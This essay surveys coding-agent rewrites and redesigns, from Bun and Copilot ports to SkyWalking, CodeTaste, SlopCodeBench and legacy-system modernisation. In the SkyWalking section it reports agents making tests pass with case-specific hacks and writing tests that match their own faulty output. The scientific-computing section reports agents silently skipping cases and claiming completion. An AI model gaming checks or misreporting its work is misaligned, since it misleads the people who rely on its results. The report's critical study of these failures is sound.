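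Toub also had some experience with this software before he ported it. He had long worked on .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, and the SDK's *Releases* page on GitHub credits him with a fix to its .NET packaging in May 2026. That is weak evidence that he was already an expert on the code he ported, because a packaging fix doesn't require much knowledge of the runtime's interior.

Knowledge of the new language may matter less. Julien Danjou of the software company Mergify shipped a port of the company's command-line tool from Python to Rust, although he can't write Rust, as he says in the title of his post.

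The agents wrote most of the Rust, at a cost of about $120,000 in tokens, the units in which companies charge for model use. Jovanović says in a heading that nobody read all of it. One person reading for 40 hours a week over the 14.5 weeks would have had to read nearly 1,400 lines an hour. Several reviewers could have shared the reading, but they had other work.

This is unusual compared with earlier agent work on .NET. Microsoft's .NET team reported in March 2026 that Copilot's coding agent had opened 878 pull requests in .NET's main codebase over ten months. The team had merged 535 of them, which added more than 95,000 lines in total. That is about 180 lines per pull request, which a reviewer can read properly. If all the new Copilot code arrived through the 128 pull requests, they averaged about 6,250 lines each, about 35 times as many. Even a diligent reviewer will probably concentrate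 on the risky parts of a change that large and rely on tests for the rest.

The .NET figures also suggest that human judgement still made a difference to small changes. About two in five of the agent's proposals had not been merged by the time of the report. Some may still have been waiting for review, and the models have improved since, so this isn't an error rate for the Copilot port. But the figures do suggest that "human review" can mean very different amounts of checking.

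GitHub also said in its promotion that the port had retained the quality of the code. End-to-end tests can't establish that, because they check what the program does, and a program with tangled code can still pass them.

One engineer could direct the change, which is the job where an expert matters least. The old code and its tests supplied much of the description of what the new code had to do, and colleagues shared the verification. The port is good evidence that one person with agents can do the translation work of a team, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if that person had no team to ask.

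### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is an agent that carries out multi-step office tasks for users. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026), by the Microsoft engineer Bas Brekelmans, describes how a small team started with an empty repository in January and launched the product worldwide about four and a half months later. The team then moved the runtime from Python to Rust while customers were using it. Agents wrote most of the code.

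Moving a live service is harder than releasing a new version of a command-line tool. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026), Cowork runs in the cloud and continues a task even after the user has switched off their laptop. Some tasks may therefore be half-finished at any moment. If Cowork has sent two of five emails when its server switches to the Rust version, the new version must correctly read the old one's record of progress, or the old version must keep running until the task is done. Otherwise, the first two recipients might get their emails again. A test that starts every task from the beginning won't reveal this fault.

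The engineers wrote the specifications and set the architecture and security boundaries themselves. Brekelmans says that agents could propose changes but "could not decide what was allowed to happen". Automated checks and reviewing agents examined every change, while people concentrated on riskier changes and those that might affect the running service, and stepped in when the checks or reviewers disagreed.

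On 21 October, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests (about 135 each) into Cowork's backend, which runs on Microsoft's servers. An engineer who spent a ten-hour day only reviewing would have had less than four and a half minutes for each one. The count covers all backend work that day, so it doesn't measure the Rust port. But at that rate a person could have read little of the team's code closely, so the team had to rely on its checks.

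Checks can be wrong too, and the team's working practices included testing them. One general way to test a check is to put a known fault into the code and see whether anything reports it. If the library's tests still pass after somebody removes the $10 cap, they evidently don't protect the cap. Testing the checks matters more when the same kind of agent writes the code, the tests and the reviews, because it may make the same mistake in all three.

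The team also recorded what it learned and limited how long automated loops could run. It hadn't planned these practices. Brekelmans writes that every few weeks the agents improved and some part of the team's process stopped working. One likely reason is that a review process designed for ten changes a day can't handle a hundred.

The Cowork team had started the system only months earlier, so its members knew what it was for and which boundaries they had set. But agents had written most of the Python that the team was now replacing, and nobody can have known all of it line by line. The case suggests that experts can understand a system's purpose and architecture without knowing its code in detail, and that a port may need less of that detailed knowledge. It doesn't show that a team could manage without understanding the purpose and architecture.

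### Stages compared with a single merge

Danjou objects to merging a million lines at once because no person can review them, even if the tests pass. He calls it "merging hope". His team moved its tool from Python to Rust one command at a time. A shim, a thin layer of connecting code, let the Rust commands run alongside those still in Python, so the team could release the tool at any point.

That worked for a small tool. For the Copilot runtime, working in stages reduced the amount of code to judge at one time from 800,000 lines to a few thousand, which is still a lot to read. Stages also make faults easier to find. If users report a fault after all 128 pull requests have gone in, a programmer can test the version from halfway through, see whether it has the fault, and keep halving the remaining range. Seven tests narrow 128 changes down to one. This works only if the program ran at each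 stage, and for much of Bun's port the Rust version didn't. Bun's team could instead compare each Rust file with its Zig original, but first it had to guess which file to look at.

Porting in stages can also preserve a very precise way to check the new code. In February 2026 Kling (2026), the founder of the Ladybird web browser project, described porting part of Ladybird's JavaScript engine to Rust with coding agents. This part turns JavaScript into bytecode, simple instructions that the rest of the engine carries out. Kling required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. Since the rest of the engine hadn't changed, identical bytecode should make it behave as before. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, while Kling would have expected it to take months by hand.

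An agent runtime is harder to compare in this way because a model's output may vary for the same prompt. Testers can remove this variation by recording the model's outputs and replaying them to both versions, although differences in timing remain.

A staged port also lets real users test each piece before the whole port is finished. They have odd files, slow networks and habits that no tester has thought of. If agents keep mistranslating a common pattern, users may run into the mistake in the third piece, and the engineer can correct the instructions before agents repeat it in the next hundred. Sumner's trial run on three files had the same purpose, but only agents checked the result. However, the Copilot runtime can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, so a fault could destroy a user's work.

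Rewriting in stages also helps when the program keeps changing. In November 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, responded to outsiders whose agents had converted its 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. Willison quotes Stenberg as saying that in the meantime, the curl project had merged more than 300 commits in a little over three weeks. These included about 200 bug fixes, some of them for security holes, that none of the Rust versions had.

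A rough calculation shows how much porting in stages might have helped. At that rate, curl's team makes about 13 changes a day. If an agent took two days to port a piece containing 1% of the code, and the changes were spread evenly, the chance that any of them touched that piece would be less than one in four. After the port, the team would make its changes to that piece in Rust. But porting in stages needs the maintainers' cooperation, which those outsiders didn't have.

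A fast enough port can avoid most of this problem without stages. Bun's took 11 days, and agents can copy over a few days' worth of missed fixes. They could also keep copying curl's fixes, as long as somebody kept paying for the work and checking the results. Copilot's port took more than three months while its team was adding features, so a single merge at the end would have required copying over far more changes.

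The difference in speed between Bun and Copilot is also smaller than it looks. Bun took about 15.5 weeks to reach a stable release, and Copilot took 14.5. Tokens cost roughly 16 cents a line for Bun and 15 cents for Copilot. The comparison is only rough, because the projects used different models and Bun's team was adding features before its release. Still, there is no sign that working in stages made the Copilot port much slower or more expensive overall.

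The main drawback of porting in stages is the joining code, which was Sumner's reason for avoiding this approach. Somebody has to write, test and later remove that code. While it is in place, the program passes data between JavaScript and Rust, which manage memory differently, and Bun's memory bugs came from a similar mixture. Converting the data each time also takes time, so a half-finished port may run slower than the original.

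Both halves may also need the same information. If the Python and Rust parts of the library program each keep a copy of what a member owes, a payment might update one copy but not the other. This couldn't happen in the old program, which had only one copy. Somebody has to decide which half will hold the official balance until the port is finished.

How much joining code a port needs depends on where its author divides the program. The library's fee calculation is easy to separate because it takes a few values and returns one. Kling began with a fairly self-contained, thoroughly tested part of Ladybird, and personally decided the order of the work and the style of the Rust through hundreds of small prompts. Bun would have been harder to divide because any of its Zig files could refer to any other.

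Downie suggests dividing the work according to what users rely on. He began porting the blogging program DasBlog by hand in 2017, and had to keep old web addresses, news feeds and passwords working. He thinks he could have given the addresses to one agent session and the logins to another, though he would still have had to combine and check their work. An agent can read the code to find where a program has few internal connections, but it would have more trouble discovering that a ten-year-old web address still matters because other sites link to it.

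## Redesigns: architectures set by a person and architectures left to agents

The ports of Bun and the Copilot runtime kept most of the old design, so the agents rarely had to decide what the parts of the program should be. In a redesign, somebody has to make those decisions before most of the code can change. In early 2026, agents wrote the code for a redesign of Apache SkyWalking, an open-source program that companies use to monitor their servers and software. The maintainer who directed the agents concluded that they couldn't have planned the redesign.

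### SkyWalking's new engines

SkyWalking is nine years old and has hundreds of production deployments. It has several small languages for processing measurements and logs. An expression in one of them might, for example, add up the requests that a server received in a minute and divide by 60. SkyWalking used to run such expressions through Groovy, a scripting language for the Java platform. The maintainer wanted to remove Groovy and handle each expression in three steps:

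1. A parser breaks the expression into its parts, such as the sum and the division.
2. A compiler turns those parts into bytecode.
3. The Java platform runs the bytecode.

The maintainer described the work in Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project*, published in March 2026. The project also replaced SkyWalking's internal queues, which reduced its threads (sequences of instructions that run alongside each other) from 36 to 15. Code that once had its own thread may now have to share one, so such a change can break parts of the program that nobody has edited. Altogether, ten large pull requests changed about 77,000 lines in five weeks. The maintainer estimates that the work would normally have taken a senior engineer five to eight months.

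Before any agent wrote code, the maintainer decided what to replace, what to replace it with and which behaviour had to stay. Agents could change anything inside the compilers, but the syntax of the small languages, the configuration keys and the names of metrics had to stay the same because users had built dashboards and alerts on them. If an agent had renamed a metric, SkyWalking would have kept running, but a user's alert on that metric might have failed to go off.

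Claude Code did most of the coding. It began in plan mode, reading the code and proposing an approach before editing anything. The maintainer found it good at tracing which functions call which and at filling in details that a person would otherwise have to look up. It couldn't supply the design principles. Google's Gemini reviewed every major pull request, partly by working through the code step by step for particular inputs. OpenAI's Codex did small, well-defined jobs and checked the tests.

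The new engines had to produce the same results as the old ones, so the maintainer could check them against each other. The maintainer had planned this from the start, and compared the results of more than 1,290 expressions in the old and new engines. For the queues and threads, they relied mainly on end-to-end tests, which start the whole server with real storage.

The agents still made mistakes that affected the design. When Claude Code ran into something that conflicted with the plan, it improvised instead of stopping to ask, and the maintainer regularly had to cancel a task, revise the plan and start again. It also made some tests pass with hacks that worked only for the case being tested. Sometimes it wrote tests whose expected values matched its own faulty results. Codex caught some of these errors.

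Comparing the engines avoids false expected values, because the old engine supplies the right ones. But tangled code can also produce correct results, so the maintainer reviewed how the code worked as well. The maintainer concluded that the rewrite broke nothing for existing users, though the account does not include a count of bugs found later.

### Could an agent have planned it?

The maintainer writes that without deep knowledge of SkyWalking's internals, "no AI could have planned these changes". Most of the evidence for this comes from after the planning, when the agents strayed from a person's plan. That is a good reason to doubt that they would have kept to their own plan, but the maintainer doesn't describe asking an agent to plan the redesign alone.

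It seems an agent could have come up with parts of the plan. The new engines follow the architecture of another SkyWalking compiler, which already worked without Groovy. An agent that read the whole codebase could have noticed this and proposed the same design for the new engines. It also wouldn't need to know SkyWalking's users to adopt the cautious rule that nothing they can see should change.

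Applying that rule is harder. A metric's name is only text in the code, so an agent might not realise that somebody's alert depends on it. Somebody also had to judge that removing Groovy was worth the risk. The expert's knowledge of users and priorities therefore seems harder to replace than knowledge of the internals, which an agent can at least read.

To test the claim fairly, researchers could give several agents the old code and the goal of removing Groovy, with no further help. Each agent would plan and carry out its own rewrite. The old engines and the end-to-end tests would be used to check each version's behavior. To compare the designs, programmers could add the same new features to each version without knowing who or what had produced it. If an agent's version passed the checks and was as easy to extend as the maintainer's, the claim would be false.

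SkyWalking is no longer suitable for this test because the finished design is public and newer models may have learned it in training. AICode, in which an agent wrote its own specification, comes closer to this kind of test.

### Keeping parallel parts in step

A program's architecture also affects how many places an agent has to change to fix one bug. One example is prettysmartdev's *amux*, a Rust program that runs several coding agents at once, each in a container that isolates it from the rest of the computer.

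People can use amux through a full-screen interface with tabs or by typing single commands. Suppose each interface has its own code for starting an agent. When someone reports a bug in the tabbed interface, a coding agent fixes it there and that interface's tests pass, but the same bug remains in the command interface. After fifty such fixes, the two interfaces behave differently. In a layered design, both interfaces call the same code to start an agent, so a bug in that code only has to be fixed once.

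In a later description that mentions version 0.8.0, prettysmartdev describes a third interface, a server that accepts commands over a network, and states that all commands work both in the full-screen interface and on their own. If each of the three has its own copy of the code that starts agents, somebody has to make the same fix three times rather than once in shared code, and an agent in a fresh session may not know that the other copies exist.

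### Choosing what to refactor

The account of SkyWalking comes from the person who directed the redesign. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison. It tested whether agents would choose the same improvements as a project's developers, using 100 large refactorings from 87 open-source projects. On average, the developers had changed about 92 files and 2,600 lines in each refactoring.

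The agents received the code from before the refactoring, without the project's history. In one version of the test, they also got a detailed description, about 1,900 characters long, of what the developers had done. In the other, they got only a description of about 38 characters naming an area to improve.

To score the results, the researchers had an agent write automatic rules that search the code for particular patterns. Some rules look for patterns that the developers removed, and others for patterns that they introduced. If the project's tests showed no major regression, the score was

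- alignment = rules satisfied ÷ all rules.

An agent scored zero if the tests showed that the program no longer worked. Otherwise, its score was the percentage of rules it satisfied, so satisfying 60 out of 80 would score 75%. The average task had about 81 rules.

GPT-5.2 did best of the five models:

| What GPT-5.2 worked from | Alignment | Tasks that passed the tests | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
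| Detailed description | 69.6% | 76% | 1,978 |
| Area only | 7.9% | 87% | 632 |
| Area, after writing a plan | 15.1% | 87% | 1,672 |
| Area, with the closest of several plans | 20.6% | 81% | 1,539 |

The developers changed 1,954 lines by the same count, which excludes comments and documentation. An agent given only an area to improve usually made a much smaller change. When the agent had to write a plan first, it attempted a change closer in size to theirs, and its alignment nearly doubled.

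In the last row, the agent wrote several plans, and another model that knew the developers' solution picked the plan closest to it. This roughly imitates an expert choosing among an agent's proposals, as SkyWalking's maintainer did when reviewing plans. The gain over a single plan was modest, and with only 100 tasks, each of the two scores has a margin of error of about six points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from several plans.

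Even with the detailed descriptions, GPT-5.2 passed the tests in only about three quarters of cases, and the other models scored between 10.7% and 34.4%. In the cases that the researchers examined, GPT-5.2 made separate, targeted edits, whereas Sonnet 4.5 often ran search-and-replace commands across the whole project and broke code outside the intended change. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, so current ones may well do better.

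### A poor design or a different one

An agent can score badly because it didn't find a good design, or because it found a good one that the developers hadn't chosen. Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't capture every valid refactoring, and the few tasks they examined closely include examples of both.

In Mockito, a Java library for writing tests, the agents were asked to "improve internal organization and naming". The developers had divided one large package into five, each with its own purpose, and renamed several central classes. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5, working directly from the instruction, corrected misspelled class names but left the organisation unchanged. They failed to find a design, rather than choosing a different one from the developers'.

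GPT-5.2 did much better on the same task when it could write several plans. Following one of them, it created all five packages and updated more than 60 files, and the program still compiled. The result scored only 22.5%, partly because the agent didn't rename the classes. So the agent could produce the developers' structure, but it hadn't chosen it on its own. It may have remembered the structure, since Mockito is a popular library and its reorganised code is public.

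The developers of AWS CLI, a tool for controlling Amazon's cloud services, had replaced an outside testing package with the equivalent that comes with Python. Sonnet 4.5 made the same replacement in 144 of 178 test files, but it loaded Python's package directly in each file, while the developers had loaded it through a module of their own. It scored 15.6%, and Thillen and colleagues concede that the penalty for this difference is "a bit harsh". The developers' approach lets them change the package in one place next time, but both approaches remove the old package. GPT-5.2 left all 178 files unchanged and added a shim to keep the old code working. It scored 3.1%, and its solution deserved a low score because the clean-up still had to be done.

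For Bytebase, a database management tool, the only instruction was to refactor the "routing system". The developers had tidied page names in the part that runs in a web browser. Sonnet 4.5 instead reorganised how the server handles requests, which is also routing, and scored zero. Its change may have been an improvement, but we can't tell from the score. A new employee given the same instruction would probably have asked which routing needed work. The agent failed more at choosing the goal than at design, because it lacked information that the developers had.

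The agents did well when there was only one sensible choice. For gqlgen, a Go library, they had to modernise the type declarations. Go had recently introduced a shorter name for a common type, and both agents replaced the old name nearly everywhere. GPT-5.2 scored 100% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 93.3%.

CodeTaste's main gap is that it has no human score, so Thillen and colleagues can't say how often a second developer, given the same 38 characters, would make the same choice as the first. If experienced programmers scored 30%, then 7.9% would look poor but not hopeless. The case studies are still good evidence that agents often attempt too little, but weaker evidence that they can't conceive a large redesign, because one agent did so in Mockito.

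### Agents extending their own code

Another way to judge a design is by how well it copes with later changes, which avoids penalising an agent merely because its design differs from the developers'. Thillen and colleagues mention two large programs that agents wrote with little direction. One was a web browser whose agents made good progress at first but then stalled, unable to extend their own code. The other was a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build the Linux kernel, but its code was rigid and inefficient.

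*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents extend their own code, using 36 programming problems with 196 steps in total. In the first step of each problem, an agent writes a small program from scratch to meet a specification. In each later step, it receives a new specification and must extend the program. Each step starts a fresh session, in which the agent has the code but no memory of writing it. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, and the tests are hidden, so the agent has to choose the architecture itself.

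In one of the problems, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first step only requires searching Python files for matching text. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches based on the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that wrote Python's rules into every function in the first step will have to rewrite much of the program in the second, while one that kept each language's rules in a separate part can add another part.

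To measure structural decay, Orlanski and colleagues calculated how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. They started with cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. A function with no choices in it has one path, and each `if` adds another. They then gave each function a mass:

- mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

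Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with complexity above 10. Suppose the library's program has one function with 100 lines and 16 paths, and ten functions with 25 lines and 4 paths each. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160. The small ones have a mass of 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 200 together. Erosion is therefore 160 ÷ 360, or about 0.44.

Across 15 models, erosion increased in 77% of the runs. In one run, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. Seven command-line options each got their own nearly identical block of code, although one shared function could have handled them all. Something similar can happen when a program has several interfaces, as amux does, because copying a block is the quickest way to finish the current step, even though it causes trouble later.

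The researchers also measured 473 open-source Python projects, which had an average erosion of 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the agents' programs. Erosion increased in 53% of the projects over their sampled histories, so decay is common in human code too, though less common than in agent code. Orlanski and colleagues calculate that erosion grew about five times faster in agent code. That comparison is rough, because a step in the benchmark adds a substantial feature to a small program, while an ordinary commit may change a few lines of a large one.

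No agent solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the steps. The core tests check behaviour that the specification states or shows. Averaged over the models, the share of steps that passed them fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Bad structure may explain some of this fall, but later steps may also be harder. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to start agents on the same later step with well-designed code.

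An agent can also fail a later step because of a bug left over from an earlier one. SlopCodeBench's strictest score also requires the program to pass all the tests from earlier steps. If an agent had an 80% chance of getting each step right and never repaired old mistakes, it would have a perfect program after five steps only 33% of the time, however good its architecture. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) likewise distinguishes code that is hard to change from failures that carry over, and notes that they need different remedies.

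### Results from late 2026

The sponsor of the benchmark, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, keeps a leaderboard of newer results. These figures come from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*:

| Model (effort setting) | Steps passing all tests | Steps passing core tests | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 14.8% | 67% | 0.49 |
| GPT-6 Astra (extra high) | 16.3% | 69% | 0.56 |
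| GPT-6.1 Sol (medium) | 14.8% | 66% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium) | 14.3% | 74% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (extra high) | 12.8% | 72% | 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (extra high) | 13.3% | 72% | 0.47 |

GPT-6 Astra passed every test at 32 of the 196 steps, only three more than GPT-5.5. Newer models have improved far more on many other coding tests. Designing for unknown future requirements may still be unusually hard for them, or the hidden tests may check details that the specifications leave unclear, which better design wouldn't help with. The core results somewhat favour the second explanation, since the newer models usually get the main behaviour right. But Orlanski and colleagues reviewed the tests against the specifications and judged every problem solvable.

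Erosion hasn't clearly improved either. All six results in the table are above the average for human projects. More effort seems to help. Opus 5.5 produced much less eroded code at its higher effort setting, but it cost about four times as much per step and passed slightly fewer steps.

Telling agents to write better code had a similar effect in the original experiments. When the instructions listed habits to avoid, such as unnecessary checks and overcomplicated structures, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. But the share of steps that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Asking for a written plan first reduced erosion to 0.29 and the share of fully correct steps to 8.2%. If lower erosion made programs much easier to extend, we would expect the agents to do better on later steps. Perhaps the agents paid less attention to details while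 tidying, or perhaps erosion isn't a very good measure of design.

Review by another agent may influence structure more than instructions do. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compares the effect of different instructions on two architectures. Instructions hardly changed one of them, but it did change when an AI reviewer considered its cohesion (how well the contents of each part belong together). This suggests that adversarial reviewers could look for structural faults as well as bugs. A change in structure isn't always an improvement, so somebody would still have to judge the result.

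Snorkel AI also lists LibraryDesignBench, which tests how well agents design libraries that other agents can use. A test like this doesn't penalize unusual designs that work, so it is a useful complement to CodeTaste. Opus 5.5 has the highest pass rate, 48.9%, which shows that current models can produce usable designs at least some of the time. How good that rate is depends on how well agents would do with libraries that people designed for the same purposes.

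### Building on agents' code and on people's code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared agents and people more directly in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They took 1,377 tasks from existing benchmarks, removed the contents of the functions each task concerned, and had an agent write the missing code from a description. They kept only the cases where the agent's version passed the same tests as the original. They then gave an agent the same follow-up task twice, once with the human code and once with the agent's code.

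The agents usually did worse with agent-written code than with human-written code. Across the four models, the success rate fell by an average of about 4 percentage points on bug fixes and 8 points on refactoring, although there were only 70 refactoring tasks. GPT-5 did slightly better at refactoring with agent code. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of tasks from professional projects. In 454 cases, the follow-up succeeded with only one of the two versions, and in 64% of those it was the human version.

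These differences are much smaller than the ones in CodeTaste. That makes sense, because people had already chosen the architecture and its functions, and the agents only filled them in. The comparison may favour the human code a little, since the developers were working from that code when they wrote their solutions to the follow-up tasks and the tests for them. The models, which include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, are no longer current.

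The researchers found that standard measures of code complexity, including cyclomatic complexity, mostly didn't predict which version succeeded. Subtle changes in how the code checks its inputs and handles errors were better predictors. This is another reason to be careful with the erosion figures.

In the library's program, for example, the original fee function might stop with an error if a book's return date is earlier than its loan date. An agent's replacement might charge nothing instead. If no test includes an impossible date, both versions pass. Suppose another agent later builds a report of faulty loan records, assuming that bad dates cause errors. The report would have worked with the original function, but it misses every faulty record with the replacement. A reviewer looking only at the code's structure might still prefer the replacement, because it could be shorter and simpler.

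## Inherited systems that nobody on the team understands

The engineers who directed the rewrites of Bun, the Copilot runtime and SkyWalking had either built those programs or worked beside people who knew them. Many organisations have nobody with that knowledge. A company may depend on a billing system after the people who wrote it have left, or a laboratory on a program whose author took another job years ago. Peterson (2026) notes in *Reviving Professorware* that PhD students write many bioinformatics tools that stay in use long after they graduate. Research groups seldom have developer time to spare for a rewrite, and new recruits rarely want to do one.

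An agent can read an entire inherited system and write down what it finds, which recovers some of what the missing expert knew. The rest has to come from running the old program, examining its data, or asking the people who use it.

### Recovering rules from code

Anthropic's code-modernization plugin for Claude Code is a package of instructions and specialised agents. The plugin's VibeIndex directory entry, *code-modernization*, lists COBOL (a business language from 1959), old Java and C++, and large web applications as targets. The data scientist Stephen Turner outlines the plugin's workflow in *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (2026).

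Suppose a water company has a billing program from 1998, and everyone who worked on it has left. The workflow would go roughly like this:

1. The agent maps dependencies, meaning which parts of the program call each other and which files they share.
2. It extracts the program's behaviour as rules that somebody can test, and cites the source code for each. One rule might read: "For customers on tariff 7, round each meter's charge down to a multiple of 5 cents before adding the charges (BILLCALC, lines 311–318)."
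3. It proposes a plan and waits for a person to approve it.
4. It writes the new program.
5. It runs the old and new programs on identical inputs and compares the results.
6. It invents more edge cases, and plants deliberate defects to check that the tests catch them.
7. It returns a verdict of proven, partly proven or not proven.

The citations are especially useful to a team without an expert. A competent programmer at the water company can compare one rule with the eight lines of code cited for it, and see whether the agent misread them, without understanding the whole program. But citations can't reveal a rule that the agent overlooked.

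The planted defects have a similar limit. Suppose a tariff 7 customer has three meters, with charges of $41.38, $27.94 and $18.57. Rounding each charge down to a multiple of 5 cents gives $41.35 + $27.90 + $18.55 = $87.80. If the agent changes the new program to round to the nearest 5 cents, the bill becomes $87.90, and a test with this customer fails as it should. But if the agent never found the rounding rule, the new program has no rounding to break. Running both programs on real bills is more likely to expose the omission, provided some of those bills are for tariff 7 customers.

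Comparing the outputs of scientific programs also requires a tolerance. Computers store most decimals approximately, so two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order can produce results that differ in the last digits. Someone has to decide how large a difference is harmless, based on what the results are for.

"Proven" is a strong word for the best verdict, because the evidence behind it consists of comparisons and tests on particular inputs, while a formal proof would cover every possible input. "Partly proven" comes with a helpful list of what is missing. "Not proven" includes the case where nothing ran at all, which a team that can't judge the code might otherwise mistake for success.

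Turner adds that a team can ask for the assessment without a rewrite, and thinks this might suit scientific code whose developer has left. His examples of rewrites by agents come from other people's projects in computational biology.

### A shopping-centre system after twenty years

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) reports the most detailed result from the owner of an old business system. Group Software, a Brazilian company, sells a shopping-centre management program that has been in use for more than two decades. It is written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2008. The researchers had Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, port 12 of the program's features to C#, a newer Microsoft language.

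Alves maintains the old program. Before the port, he went through the code for the 12 features and catalogued 331 things it did: 160 rules, such as calculations or checks on user input, and 171 database operations. The agent got the original files, notes on how the old code was organised, and the target architecture. It ported each feature in a single session without human help. Afterwards, Alves looked for each of the 331 items in the new code and ran both versions to compare the data they had stored.

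| Complexity of feature | Number of features | Behaviour preserved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 92% | $1.66 |
| Medium | 4 | 81% | $4.97 |
| High | 2 | 47% | $10.23 |

Overall, the agent preserved 70% of the items. The sessions took 59 minutes in total and cost $50.29.

In 94 of the 100 failures, the agent left something out even though it had the relevant code. In the other six, the code it wrote did the wrong thing. The largest group, 42 failures, came from functions that accompany the main one, such as bulk data import or reporting. In one case, the old program emailed the managers who had to approve a large purchase and kept the request pending until they approved it. The new program recorded the request as open and emailed nobody.

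A rule's location in the code seems to have mattered as much as its complexity. Three of the medium features had their rules together in well-organised files, and the agent preserved 92% to 95% of those rules. The fourth had its rules scattered through the code for on-screen forms, and the agent preserved half of them. Even the simple feature for managing brands lost a filter that hid invalid records, because the filter was in the form that displayed the list.

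Another lost rule stopped users from deleting certain codes. Some of these codes came from a setting that the program loaded from its database at startup, so an agent that found the rule would still have had to look in the database to learn which codes it protected.

These numbers are probably worse than a careful project would get today. The agent had one attempt, didn't extract the rules in a separate step, and got no feedback from comparisons with the old program. Alves and colleagues tested only two complex features, and they expect repeated rounds to produce better results. Newer models may also miss less.

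But omissions are hard for a team without an expert to notice. The new purchasing code looks sensible to someone who doesn't know about the emails. Alves could find what was missing because he had his own list of 331 items. A team without him would have to get the list from an agent, which might overlook the same things.

Swimm, which sells a rival tool, tested how well Claude extracts business rules from COBOL. It reported that Claude missed 27.5% of the rules and got others wrong, while Swimm's own product found every rule with perfect accuracy. A perfect score for the company running the test isn't very persuasive, but the figure for Claude is close to the 31% of rules that the agent failed to preserve in the shopping-centre program. An article in the trade magazine TechChannel describes a similar test of Opus 4.6 on the programs that calculate US Medicare payments. It argues that finding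 most of the rules is not enough when the rest determine whether a payment is correct.

A team can look for some of the gaps mechanically. Since every extracted rule cites its source, a short script can list the lines of the old program that no rule cites, and an agent can reread them. The team can also run a coverage tool on the old program during the comparison. If the lines that email the managers never ran, the comparison didn't test the emails, even if the old and new programs matched perfectly.

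### Scientific programs without a maintainer

The people who wrote a piece of scientific software have often left too, but its users are experts in the subject. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, collects eight projects in which scientists used coding agents. OpenAI, which sells a coding agent, published the report in July 2026, and the scientists themselves reported most of the results.

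One group used agents to rewrite STAR in Rust. STAR takes short stretches of RNA sequence, called reads, and finds where each belongs in a genome. Many research pipelines depend on its more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, but nobody actively maintains them. In a test on 10,000 yeast reads, the Rust version agreed with the original on 99.815% of single reads and 99.883% of paired ones. Agents reached roughly 90% agreement, but further progress required people to trace individual reads through both programs and find where they diverged.

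At 99.815%, about 18 reads in 10,000 still differ, and a biologist would have to judge whether that matters. Differences in reads that could belong in several places may be harmless, but differences that all fall in one gene could change the result of a study of that gene. Yeast is also probably an easy test, because STAR's speciality is RNA spliced together from separate stretches of the genome, and few genes in the usual laboratory yeast are spliced.

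The group could judge such things because its members knew the field, even though they hadn't written STAR. One of them, Rob Patro, had written Salmon, another RNA-sequence analysis program. Phil Ewels, who also contributed, had an agent rewrite a quality-control tool called dupRadar in Rust, a language he had never written. Ewels (2026) recounts in *rewrites.bio* that the new version produced matching output within an hour and covered 15 quality checks by the end of the weekend. It became RustQC, which cut the processing time for one dataset of 186 million reads from more than 15 hours to 15 minutes. Here too, many odd cases appeared only when the team ran the tool on real data at full scale.

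In seven of the eight projects, people decided what would count as success and investigated the differences. They found that they could not rely on an agent's report that it had finished. The agents changed default values or silently skipped cases, and the output still looked plausible. Checks could also mislead the agents. In the HelixForge project, a faulty check raised a false alarm and the agent changed a correct program in response, so somebody had to understand the data well enough to suspect the check.

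In the eighth project, by contrast, the agent worked with essentially no human help after the first prompt. It built its own tests for HI.SIM, a program that simulates DNA sequencing, and cut the running time by 31% while keeping the output identical byte for byte. This is good evidence that an agent can work alone when it can check its results exactly against the old output, but it isn't evidence about a rewrite, because the agent made only a small set of local edits.

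The AI company Mistral gave AI agents more autonomy in a full rewrite. Its *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes moving 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++ for a European energy operator. The program, an underground reservoir simulator, had no test suite, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments.

Mistral first built a way to compare the old and new programs. Agents added lines to the Fortran code to record values partway through a calculation, and tests in C++ checked whether the new code reached the same values. More than a hundred agents then documented the program. They began with the routines that called no others and worked upwards, so an agent documenting a large routine could rely on descriptions of the smaller ones that routine called.

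For the port itself, Mistral made three attempts:

- Agents translated each routine on their own for a week. The C++ worked, but it kept Fortran's structure, including the global memory that any part of the program could change.
- Agents with separate roles (planner, coder, tester and reviewer) wrote much better code. But they eventually hit bugs that they couldn't fix, and stalled.
- A person ran a similar group of agents one module at a time and stepped in when they got stuck. Mistral kept this arrangement.

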